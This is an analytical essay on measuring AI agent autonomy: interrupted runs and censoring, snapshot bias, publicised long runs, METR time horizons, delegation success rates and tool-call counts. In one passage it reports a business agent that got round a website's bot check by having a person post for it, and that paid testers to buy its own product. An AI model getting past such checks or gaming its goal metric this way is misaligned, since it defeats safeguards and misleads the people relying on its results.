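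The 99.9th percentile, however, could be sensitive to interruptions. If one in 50 interrupted turns would otherwise have lasted more than 45 minutes, the share of turns that long would double, from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

Longer turns are also more likely to be interrupted. Suppose users interrupt at a steady rate of 1% per minute. If turns average about four minutes, as in the TraceLab logs, users would interrupt roughly 4% of them, close to what Baumann and colleagues found. A one-minute turn would have a 1% chance of being interrupted, and a 45-minute turn a 36% chance. The published 99.9th percentile could therefore understate how long the agents would have continued without interruptions.

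### When the reason for stopping matters

The Kaplan–Meier method works only if an interrupted run would otherwise have continued like the runs that were still going. Clark and colleagues call censoring that meets this condition "noninformative". A time limit set in advance usually meets it, because the limit applies regardless of how the run is going. *Too much information*, a study of programs that solve logic problems, uses the method because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too much computing.

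A time limit may be too long to matter. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave each agent session up to two hours. The median session lasted 3 to 12 minutes for most models and 29 minutes for the slowest, so the limit can't have changed the medians.

Users who interrupt usually have a reason, and it often concerns how the run is going. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code:

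| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

These reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

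The second reason clearly violates the condition. A run that hangs would probably have lasted longer than the others, perhaps forever, so treating it like the others makes the estimate too low. A user who takes over for the final test may have interrupted an agent that was nearly done, which would make the estimate too high. For corrections, the largest group, the direction of the error is unclear. An agent that has misunderstood the request might finish quickly with the wrong result or spend an hour looking for a file that doesn't exist.

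The error can be large. Suppose half of all runs finish at minute 10, and the other half hang and would never finish, so users stop them at minute 5. The only runs left just before minute 10 are those that didn't hang, and all of them finish. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is then that every run finishes within ten minutes, although half never would.

Medical researchers have the same problem when one event prevents another. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives the example of five patients with artificial hips. Three have their implants replaced, and two die before they need a replacement. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of replacement is 100%, although 60% of the patients had one.

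*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that nobody can test whether two competing events are independent, because the second can't be observed once the first has happened. Nobody knows when an interrupted agent run would have finished, so more data of the same kind would not show whether interruptions are independent of finishing times.

One approach is to calculate the range the data allow without assuming anything about the interrupted runs. In the example, the median would be 20 minutes if all five interrupted runs had been about to end. If none would ever have ended, half of the runs would still be going after an hour, so the median would be at least 60 minutes.

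The other is to report how often each ending occurs within a given time. In the example, five of the ten runs (50%) finish within an hour, users cut off four, and one is still going. According to the Kaplan–Meier curve, 71% would have finished by then if nobody had interrupted. This estimate depends on the condition holding, which cannot be tested. The 50% describes the agent as people use it, and a customer deciding whether to wait at the desk probably needs that figure. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight would prefer the 71%.

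### Catching runs in progress

The opposite error comes from counting only the runs under way at a particular moment. A manager might check a dashboard at noon to see how long the agents on it have been working, or an analyst might select all the runs active at midnight.

Suppose an agent does 100 runs one after another, 99 lasting one minute each and one lasting 101 minutes, for a total of 200 minutes. A randomly chosen moment has a 101/200 chance, or about half, of falling during the 101-minute run, even though that is only one run in a hundred. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that someone who looks in at noon is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one.

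Knight, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, give the size of this effect for the average. If the durations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average total duration of those in progress at a random moment is

$$\mu\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

In the example, the mean run lasts 2 minutes and the variance, σ², is 99. Runs in progress at a random moment therefore have an average total length of 2 × (1 + 99/4) = 51.5 minutes, about 26 times the mean for all runs.

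The dashboard would show a smaller average, about 26 minutes, because its runs haven't finished and a random moment falls on average halfway through a run. The censoring partly offsets the excess of long runs, but the result is still 13 times too high. The two effects cancel exactly if durations follow an exponential distribution, in which a run is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted.

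Agent turns don't seem to follow an exponential distribution, which has a mean 1.4 times its median. In the TraceLab logs, the mean turn was nearly seven times the median. With so many short turns and a few very long ones, a snapshot would probably overstate the average.

The correction can also be large in real data. Knight and colleagues reanalysed surveys in which people currently in sex work reported how long they had been doing it. Their correction reduced the estimated average total duration for Africa from 5.5 years, the figure in an earlier review, to 2.1 years.

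A snapshot is still the right sample for some purposes, such as when a security team wants to know how many agents are running unattended right now. Most of those agents may well be in the middle of long runs, so it would be a mistake to use their durations to describe what happens when a user sends a request.

### Choosing the run to publicise

Announcing one remarkable run is a much stronger form of selection than taking a snapshot. The longest run also gets longer as people use a product more. In Jellyfish's data, turns became ten times rarer as the duration grew about 3.5 times. If that pattern continued far beyond the data, and the agent and the kind of users stayed the same, the longest of 1,000 turns would last roughly an hour and a half and the longest of a million nearly three days.

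In 2025, Replit advertised up to 200 minutes of autonomous work. Three runs from 2026 are much longer, and their publishers give enough detail to show how the time was spent.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* documents how Claude agents rewrote the theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer could check every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces the solution of an open problem about the equations of fluid flow. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a company gave an agent an iPhone app and a bank account and told it to grow the business as much as possible.

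| Run | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, 11 days | the agents start on a new platform | the platform marks the theorem as proved | Dozens | The first complete computer-checked proof |
| Navier–Stokes, 88 hours | the first agents start | the agents reach a solution | About 10,000 in the successful group | A proof that the equations can break down |
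| Business, 24 hours | the agent starts | the time set in advance is up | One | Five more users and no revenue |

The choice of stop event also matters here. OpenAI's agents needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, so the effort could equally be said to have taken 105 hours. The Fermat clock stopped after the platform had tested each theorem separately, but before the team recompiled all of them the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after. The 24 hours of the business run measure only how long Bottleneck Labs chose to wait, because the agent was still trying to attract users as the deadline approached.

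### What the headline durations leave out

The eleven days begin with the attempt that succeeded. According to Anthropic, several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic doesn't say how long those attempts lasted. Work from them makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, so the eleven days seem to leave out time that contributed to the result.

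OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous mathematical questions, and on several others. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The 88-hour figure is for Navier–Stokes, the problem OpenAI decided to concentrate on after its agents had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

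Neither of the mathematical runs was fully unsupervised. In the Fermat run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, but they did comment on priorities. One instruction was to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". A few such messages probably contributed little to the proof, but by a strict definition each one ends a stretch of unsupervised run time. Anthropic doesn't list when people sent them.

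OpenAI's staff intervened more. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through and used Codex to pass the best ideas from each group to the others.

Whether outside mathematicians' work helped is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI says that a rumour inspired the effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

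Even the business agent had outside help. When a website's bot check blocked it from posting on a patient forum, it emailed the founder of the patients' group, who agreed to post for it.

The business agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours, an average of one every 77 seconds. The computer ran out of memory and crashed during the run, which stopped the agent's work for three hours. Without those hours, the average is one call every 67 seconds. Neither average shows how much of the remaining time the agent spent waiting for web pages or email replies.

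For the mathematical runs, the reports don't separate generation from tool time. Lean has to compile each proof, and the new platform was built partly to make this faster. Compiling the finished Fermat proof from scratch takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, so the agents may have spent a good deal of the eleven days waiting for the compiler.

A project can last eleven days without any single agent running that long. The Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens. At the 65 tokens per second that Goedecke gives for Opus 4.6, one agent would need almost three years to produce them. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would take it more than 60 years. The actual models may run at different speeds, but totals this large still mean that the projects' durations depend heavily on how many agents worked in parallel.

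### One run is enough to prove possibility

Despite these objections, a single verified run does prove that something is possible. Before August 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that AI agents could keep a project of nearly 30,000 interdependent theorems consistent until it was finished. The Fermat proof shows that they can, and the failed attempts before it don't make it less correct.

People outside Anthropic can also check the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks it extremely unlikely that the agents exploited a bug in Lean to complete the proof. He also says that the proof follows the existing literature and adds no new mathematics, but that it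 now looks feasible to formalise modern research as it is published.

A single success gives little information about how often such runs succeed. If each attempt had a 10% chance, a company that made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success to announce. Readers need the number of attempts to estimate the success rate, and Anthropic says only that "a number" of the early ones failed. It also reports a second, smaller success, in which agents on three personal subscriptions used the same platform to formalise another theorem in three days. That makes it less likely that the first success was luck, but the second project was also in formal mathematics, where a computer can reject every faulty step. The business agent had no comparable check on its decisions and ended up paying testers to buy its own product.

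A run's verified result, not its duration, proves what is possible, because an agent can run for 24 hours and earn nothing. In the robotics study, the model with the longest sessions, a median of 29 minutes, improved its score by 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol improved by 20 points in three-minute sessions.

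## Measuring work by the time a person would need

Reported run lengths depend on servers, test suites and which runs are published. Measuring a task by the time a skilled person would need for it avoids these influences. A bug that an engineer can fix in two hours is a two-hour task, whether the agent fixes it in ten minutes or spends a night waiting for tests. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

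### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks. It calculates a model's horizon in five steps:

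1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task.
3. The agent attempts every task several times without human help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer, to the agent's success rates.
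5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, suppose three engineers finish a task in one, two and four hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, so this is a two-hour task. (The ordinary mean would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest engineer.) Suppose the suite contains this task and four others, and an agent makes ten attempts at each:

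| Task length | Successes in ten attempts | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 19% |

The best fit has a β of about 1.06 and an h of two hours, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours. The curve crosses 80% at 32 minutes, which is the agent's 80% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

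The fit can also give odd results, because one curve has to describe tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length.

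### Human hours and agent hours

METR explains on its website that the "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. An agent with a two-hour horizon may never have run for two hours. The name suggests the length of time an agent can work alone, but METR answers "No" to the question of whether it means that.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they have less to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than people.

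METR doesn't publish exact agent times, because they vary greatly with the company that serves the model and with the agent's set-up. The four versions of the 40-step turn lasted between 11 and 39 minutes, but they would count as the same task with the same outcome, so the differences wouldn't affect a time horizon.

Giving an agent more of the same work also can't raise its horizon. METR considers a task long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this rule, renaming a function in 400 files wouldn't be a long task, however long the agent took.

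The time a person needs can also include waiting. METR's suite includes tasks such as training a classifier, where the person has to wait for the training to finish. A slow computer could therefore make a task look harder than it is.

### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic's study of Claude Code cites METR's time-horizon estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and reports that the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is based on the time a person would need and the second on how long the agent ran, so neither their ratio nor their difference measures how much of the agent's autonomy users leave unused.

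| | Nearly five hours | About 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time | A skilled person's | The agent's |
| Which tasks | METR's test suite | Whatever users asked for |
| Success | Half of attempts succeed | Any turn counts, successful or not |
| Human involvement during the run | None | Users can interrupt |
| Effect of a faster server | None | The turn gets shorter |

The whole gap could arise because one figure measures a person's time and the other measures the agent's. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that would take a person 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes. A user whose turn lasted 42 minutes might therefore have given the agent a task at the limit of its horizon. But the turn might equally have consisted of a five-minute fix and a slow test suite.

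The five-hour figure is also imprecise. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even if dividing the horizon by 42 minutes made sense, the result could be anywhere from 2.6 to 29.

To find out whether users hold agents back, a researcher would need to measure the work in each turn and the model's horizon in the same unit. One way would be to estimate how long a person would have needed for the work in each turn, and compare that with the model's horizon on similar work.

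### METR's results in November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

It has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

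Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

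Work of this kind is hard to assign a time horizon. An experienced researcher might design a good evaluation in a day, while another might spend a week on a bad one, and no program can distinguish the two. The time a person would need predicts an agent's success better when the main difficulty is the amount of work than when it is deciding what is worth doing, which is also a large part of what people mean by autonomy.

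### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has applied human time to the tasks its own researchers give to agents. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete these tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures measure unsupervised work more directly than turn duration does, because a task counts only if the agent succeeded without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the number of successes at that length.

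These hours are estimates, unlike METR's task lengths, which come from timing people. The September report describes the difficulty bands as the estimated time a human would take. It uses an AI agent to classify whether tasks succeeded and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) confirms that the November bands also rest on estimated human effort. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of two, a task in the two-to-four-hour band belongs in a neighbouring one.

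The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from researchers learning which tasks suit the agents, and the rest from more capable models.

A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies so much with the type of work. OpenAI estimated success rates for October of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. Suppose researchers delegated only these two types of work, and monitoring rose from 10% of tasks to 40%. The overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%, even if agents got no better at either type.

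The mix of tasks could also have hidden some of the progress. Researchers who see an agent succeed may give it harder work of the same estimated length, such as a vague request instead of a detailed one. OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating the October figure with March's mix of tasks, as with the users in the Claude Code example.

The November report also shows that agents' average run time per researcher rose elevenfold, to about 46 hours a day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The success rates in the table grew two- to threefold, though possibly over a different period. Run time can grow simply because researchers start more agents at once, which doesn't by itself raise a success rate.

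### Time saved by the people using agents

A horizon or a success rate describes what the agent can do. To find out how much time people save, one has to compare the time a task would have taken without the agent with the time the person actually spent. In February 2026, METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. For each person and day, it calculated

$$\text{time savings factor}=\frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time the person spent with AI}}$$

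A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the work. It was told to ignore failed attempts, abandoned requests and time spent configuring the agent. To measure the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message.

The agent's run time therefore hardly affects the result. Suppose an engineer types a request at 9:05, goes to a meeting and types the next message at 11:45. The engineer's time is counted as two windows, or 20 minutes. If the work would have taken three hours by hand, the time savings factor is nine, whether the agent ran for over two hours or finished at 9:15.

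The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise skip. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in a small sample.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.
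- The estimates by the language model were on average within two to three times those of the staff, and usually higher.
- The transcripts leave out the rest of the day. With four hours of coding at a factor of four and four hours of meetings, the eight hours hold 20 hours' worth of work, a factor of only 2.5 overall.

The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time. Running agents in parallel lets one person work on several tasks at once, but METR can't tell whether this caused the time saving, or whether the additional tasks were worth doing.

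An experiment can replace the estimates with measurements. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, so it was 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but neither a choice of easier tasks nor a guess about human time can explain the difference.

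### Which people, and which attempts

One problem with METR's task lengths is that the people it times, though skilled, don't know the code they are working on. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held for other tasks, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. METR therefore suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

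METR also leaves failed attempts out of the task lengths. In the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. An attempt that someone gives up on is censored, like an interrupted run. Suppose two engineers finish a task in one and four hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful attempts is two hours. Counting the failed attempt as six hours raises the mean to 2.9 hours, which is still too low because the third engineer would have needed more than six hours to finish.

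METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If someone misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after an hour, the task doesn't necessarily take longer than an hour.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, finds that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all task lengths are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. The trend would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, for example because METR assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

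Random errors in the task lengths have the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, it relies on an expert's guess, and 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which makes the best models' measured horizons too high. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

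Raising a horizon by 28–47% and then lowering it by 30% would leave it between 10% lower and 3% higher. The two corrections come from different analyses, so they can't be relied on to cancel out, but neither is large compared with the confidence intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times are more often guessed for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

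### An uneven scale of difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, test this with the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

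They find that the difficulty of a task for models rises fairly steadily with the time a person needs, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore not much harder for a model than one that takes three. An increase in a model's horizon from four minutes to 15 may reflect very little improvement. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

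This weakens comparisons between older models such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes. It matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well overall, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks of 20 or 50 hours, and the suite they analysed has too few long tasks to reveal it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking the relationship again whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

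The relationship between human time and difficulty also differs between kinds of work. A person finds a button on a screen in a second without thinking of it as work, but the models METR tested perceived screens poorly. This is partly why METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

### The benchmark and the workplace

The widest gap is between METR's suite and the figures companies collect from their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons and compares these with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares 26.7 hours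 with an OpenAI figure 133 times smaller, which puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

Independent evidence supports the direction of this claim. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on messier ones, such as those with a changing environment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

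The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. One criticism Naam responds to is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that can't work, or to use a dataset it can't access. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but agents still encounter them in everyday work.

In the earlier example, the agent had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Suppose that a share of tasks at every length is impossible, and the agent does as well as before on the rest:

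| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 32 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 26 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 14 minutes | None |

If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length, but the 50% horizon falls by less than half. METR similarly notes that if 2% of its own tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would drop to zero.

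The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and 35% in the band above. A logistic curve through the middle of each band crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. METR's longest horizon, 27 hours, is about 12 times as long as the 2.2 hours for OpenAI's agents.

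Much of the gap between OpenAI's 2.2 hours and METR's 27 hours could come from whose time each estimate measures. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project, 2.2 hours of their work would take a contractor 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's figure. The ratio comes from a small set of tasks and may not apply at OpenAI, but it is large enough that the two results might not conflict.

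Naam also responds to suggestions that the Epoch index isn't the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data. The conversion does add uncertainty, since it replaces a measured horizon with a predicted one. Whether Anthropic is far ahead is hard to check because, as Naam complains, the company hasn't released comparable figures. Epoch AI's test gives some reason to doubt that it is, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short.

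OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by timing people on a random sample of the tasks it delegates. If some of those people knew the project and others didn't, OpenAI could also work out how many of METR's hours correspond to one of its own.

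## Counting decisions instead of minutes

To say how long a task takes a human, someone has to time a person or guess. Counting an agent's steps or tool calls requires neither, because the harness already logs every call. The count also stays the same when a server slows down or a test suite grows. For example, all four versions of the 40-step turn had 40 tool calls.

### Tool calls per turn

In the June TraceLab logs, Zhu and colleagues counted tool calls as well as minutes:

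| Per turn | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
| Steps started by a tool result | 1 | 7.8 | 20 | 86 |
| Duration | 38 s | 4.3 min | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |

Tool call counts are almost as skewed as durations. The 99th percentile is more than 50 times the median for tool calls and nearly 70 times for duration. A few turns contain far more tool calls than the rest, so slow tools can't be the only reason durations have such a long tail.

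Some companies already treat such counts as a sign of autonomy. In December 2025, Anthropic compared 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff. Between February and August 2025, the average transcript's longest unbroken chain of tool calls rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and its number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic concludes that its staff gave Claude more autonomy. That may be right, but the staff also used Claude for different work by August. For example, the share of transcripts about building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

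GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score*, a metric in a product for software teams, depends on whether a session reaches ten tool calls. The company warns that a developer who runs nine-call sessions all day will score lower than one who occasionally runs a ten-call session. It also points out that a 50-call session that achieved nothing scores higher than a ten-call session that delivered a feature.

### The same repair in 6 calls and in 40

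Suppose a website logs its users out immediately because the program stores expiry times in seconds but reads them as milliseconds in four places. Two agents fix the bug and end up with identical code.

| What the agent does | Calls by the first agent | Calls by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the failing test | 1 | 1 |
| Finds and reads nine files | 1 | 12 |
| Corrects the four places | 1 | 4 |
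| Reruns the failing test | 1 | 4 |
| Starts the full test suite | 1 | 1 |
| Checks whether the suite has finished | 0 | 17 |
| Looks over the changes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 40 |

The first agent writes one script that prints all nine files and another that makes all four corrections, and its harness waits for the test suite to finish. The second agent searches three times, opens the files one by one and reruns the failing test after each correction. Its harness runs the suite in the background, so the agent keeps checking on it.

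Both agents make the same two decisions. They correct the code that reads the times instead of the code that stores them, and they tell the developer about a similar mistake in the billing code without fixing it. The second agent makes nearly seven times as many calls but no more decisions. If each repair were a whole session, only the second would reach GitKraken's threshold.

Checks like the 17 in the example are common. Of the 253,000 Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time in two ways, about 61,000, or 24%, were to write_stdin, the tool that Codex mostly uses to wait for running commands. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that developers combine several tool calls into one to reduce the overhead of switching between model and tools. If harness developers follow this advice, call counts will fall even if agents do the same work.

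The number of calls also depends on the settings. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 went from 24.2 to 43.4 actions when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting, with the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code went from 31.3 at low effort to 54.4 at the highest. The extra actions were largely exploration and inspection. They may well improve the result, but the user gave the agent no more latitude than before.

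Step counts also vary with the harness and the model. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research work, runs averaged 8 to 9 steps in one harness, Hermes Agent, and 15 to 16 in another, Mini-SWE-Agent. One run in Claude Code took 131 steps, and the paper attributes runs this long to redundant work by a struggling model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found a median of about 40 steps for the smallest Nemotron-3 model it tested and over 70 for the largest.

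### Steps that follow from the last result

Many calls leave the agent little choice. If a test fails with an error on line 40 of a file, almost any agent will open that file next. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which the agent had to find the files that a repair would have to change. In 69% of the cases where the agent turned to something it hadn't visited before, an earlier tool result had already mentioned it. At some points, the agent took the same action every time the researchers restarted it there.

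But a mention doesn't make a step inevitable, since a search may return 30 files to choose from. A simple rule that guessed three candidates from the latest tool result included the right one in only 33% of cases. It is therefore hard to tell from a log what share of steps involve a choice, and someone first has to define what counts as one.

### A working definition

A decision can be defined as a point in a run where the agent had real alternatives and its choice affected the outcome. By this definition, renaming a function in 400 files according to a fixed rule involves no decisions, while deleting a database index to speed up an application involves at least one, even if the whole turn takes two minutes.

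He and colleagues express the second half of the definition as a formula. Let Y be the outcome of the run, a the action the agent took at step t, a′ an alternative, and τ everything that happened before step t. The effect of choosing the alternative is

$$\theta_t(a,a')=\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{A_t=a'}-Y_{A_t=a}\mid \tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

For example, if runs continued from the same point succeed 50% of the time after a and 70% of the time after a′, the effect is 20 percentage points.

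The result depends on which outcome one measures. In the login repair, correcting the code that stores the times could pass the same tests, but the program would then misread the times it had already stored. An analyst who looked only at the tests would conclude that the choice didn't matter. Similarly, a study by He and colleagues found that in 73% of tasks, a different action could change whether the agent found all the correct files, while in 99% it could change the proportion of correct files the agent found.

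An agent can also have alternatives that it never takes. Suppose a model, restarted repeatedly from the same point, deletes the index every time. The reruns would show no variation, but the deletion is still a decision because the developer might have preferred rewriting the query. For steps like this, He and colleagues substitute another action and actually run it.

Decisions don't correspond one-to-one with calls either. A single call that writes a 200-line script can involve a dozen decisions, and deciding to leave the billing code alone, as in the example, requires no call.

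### What labelling would take

An analyst labeling decisions this way would need the full text of each run and a copy of the files at each step. The public TraceLab logs wouldn't be enough, because they leave out the text of messages and commands. The analyst would then have to list the plausible alternatives at each point, continue the run from some of them and grade the results.

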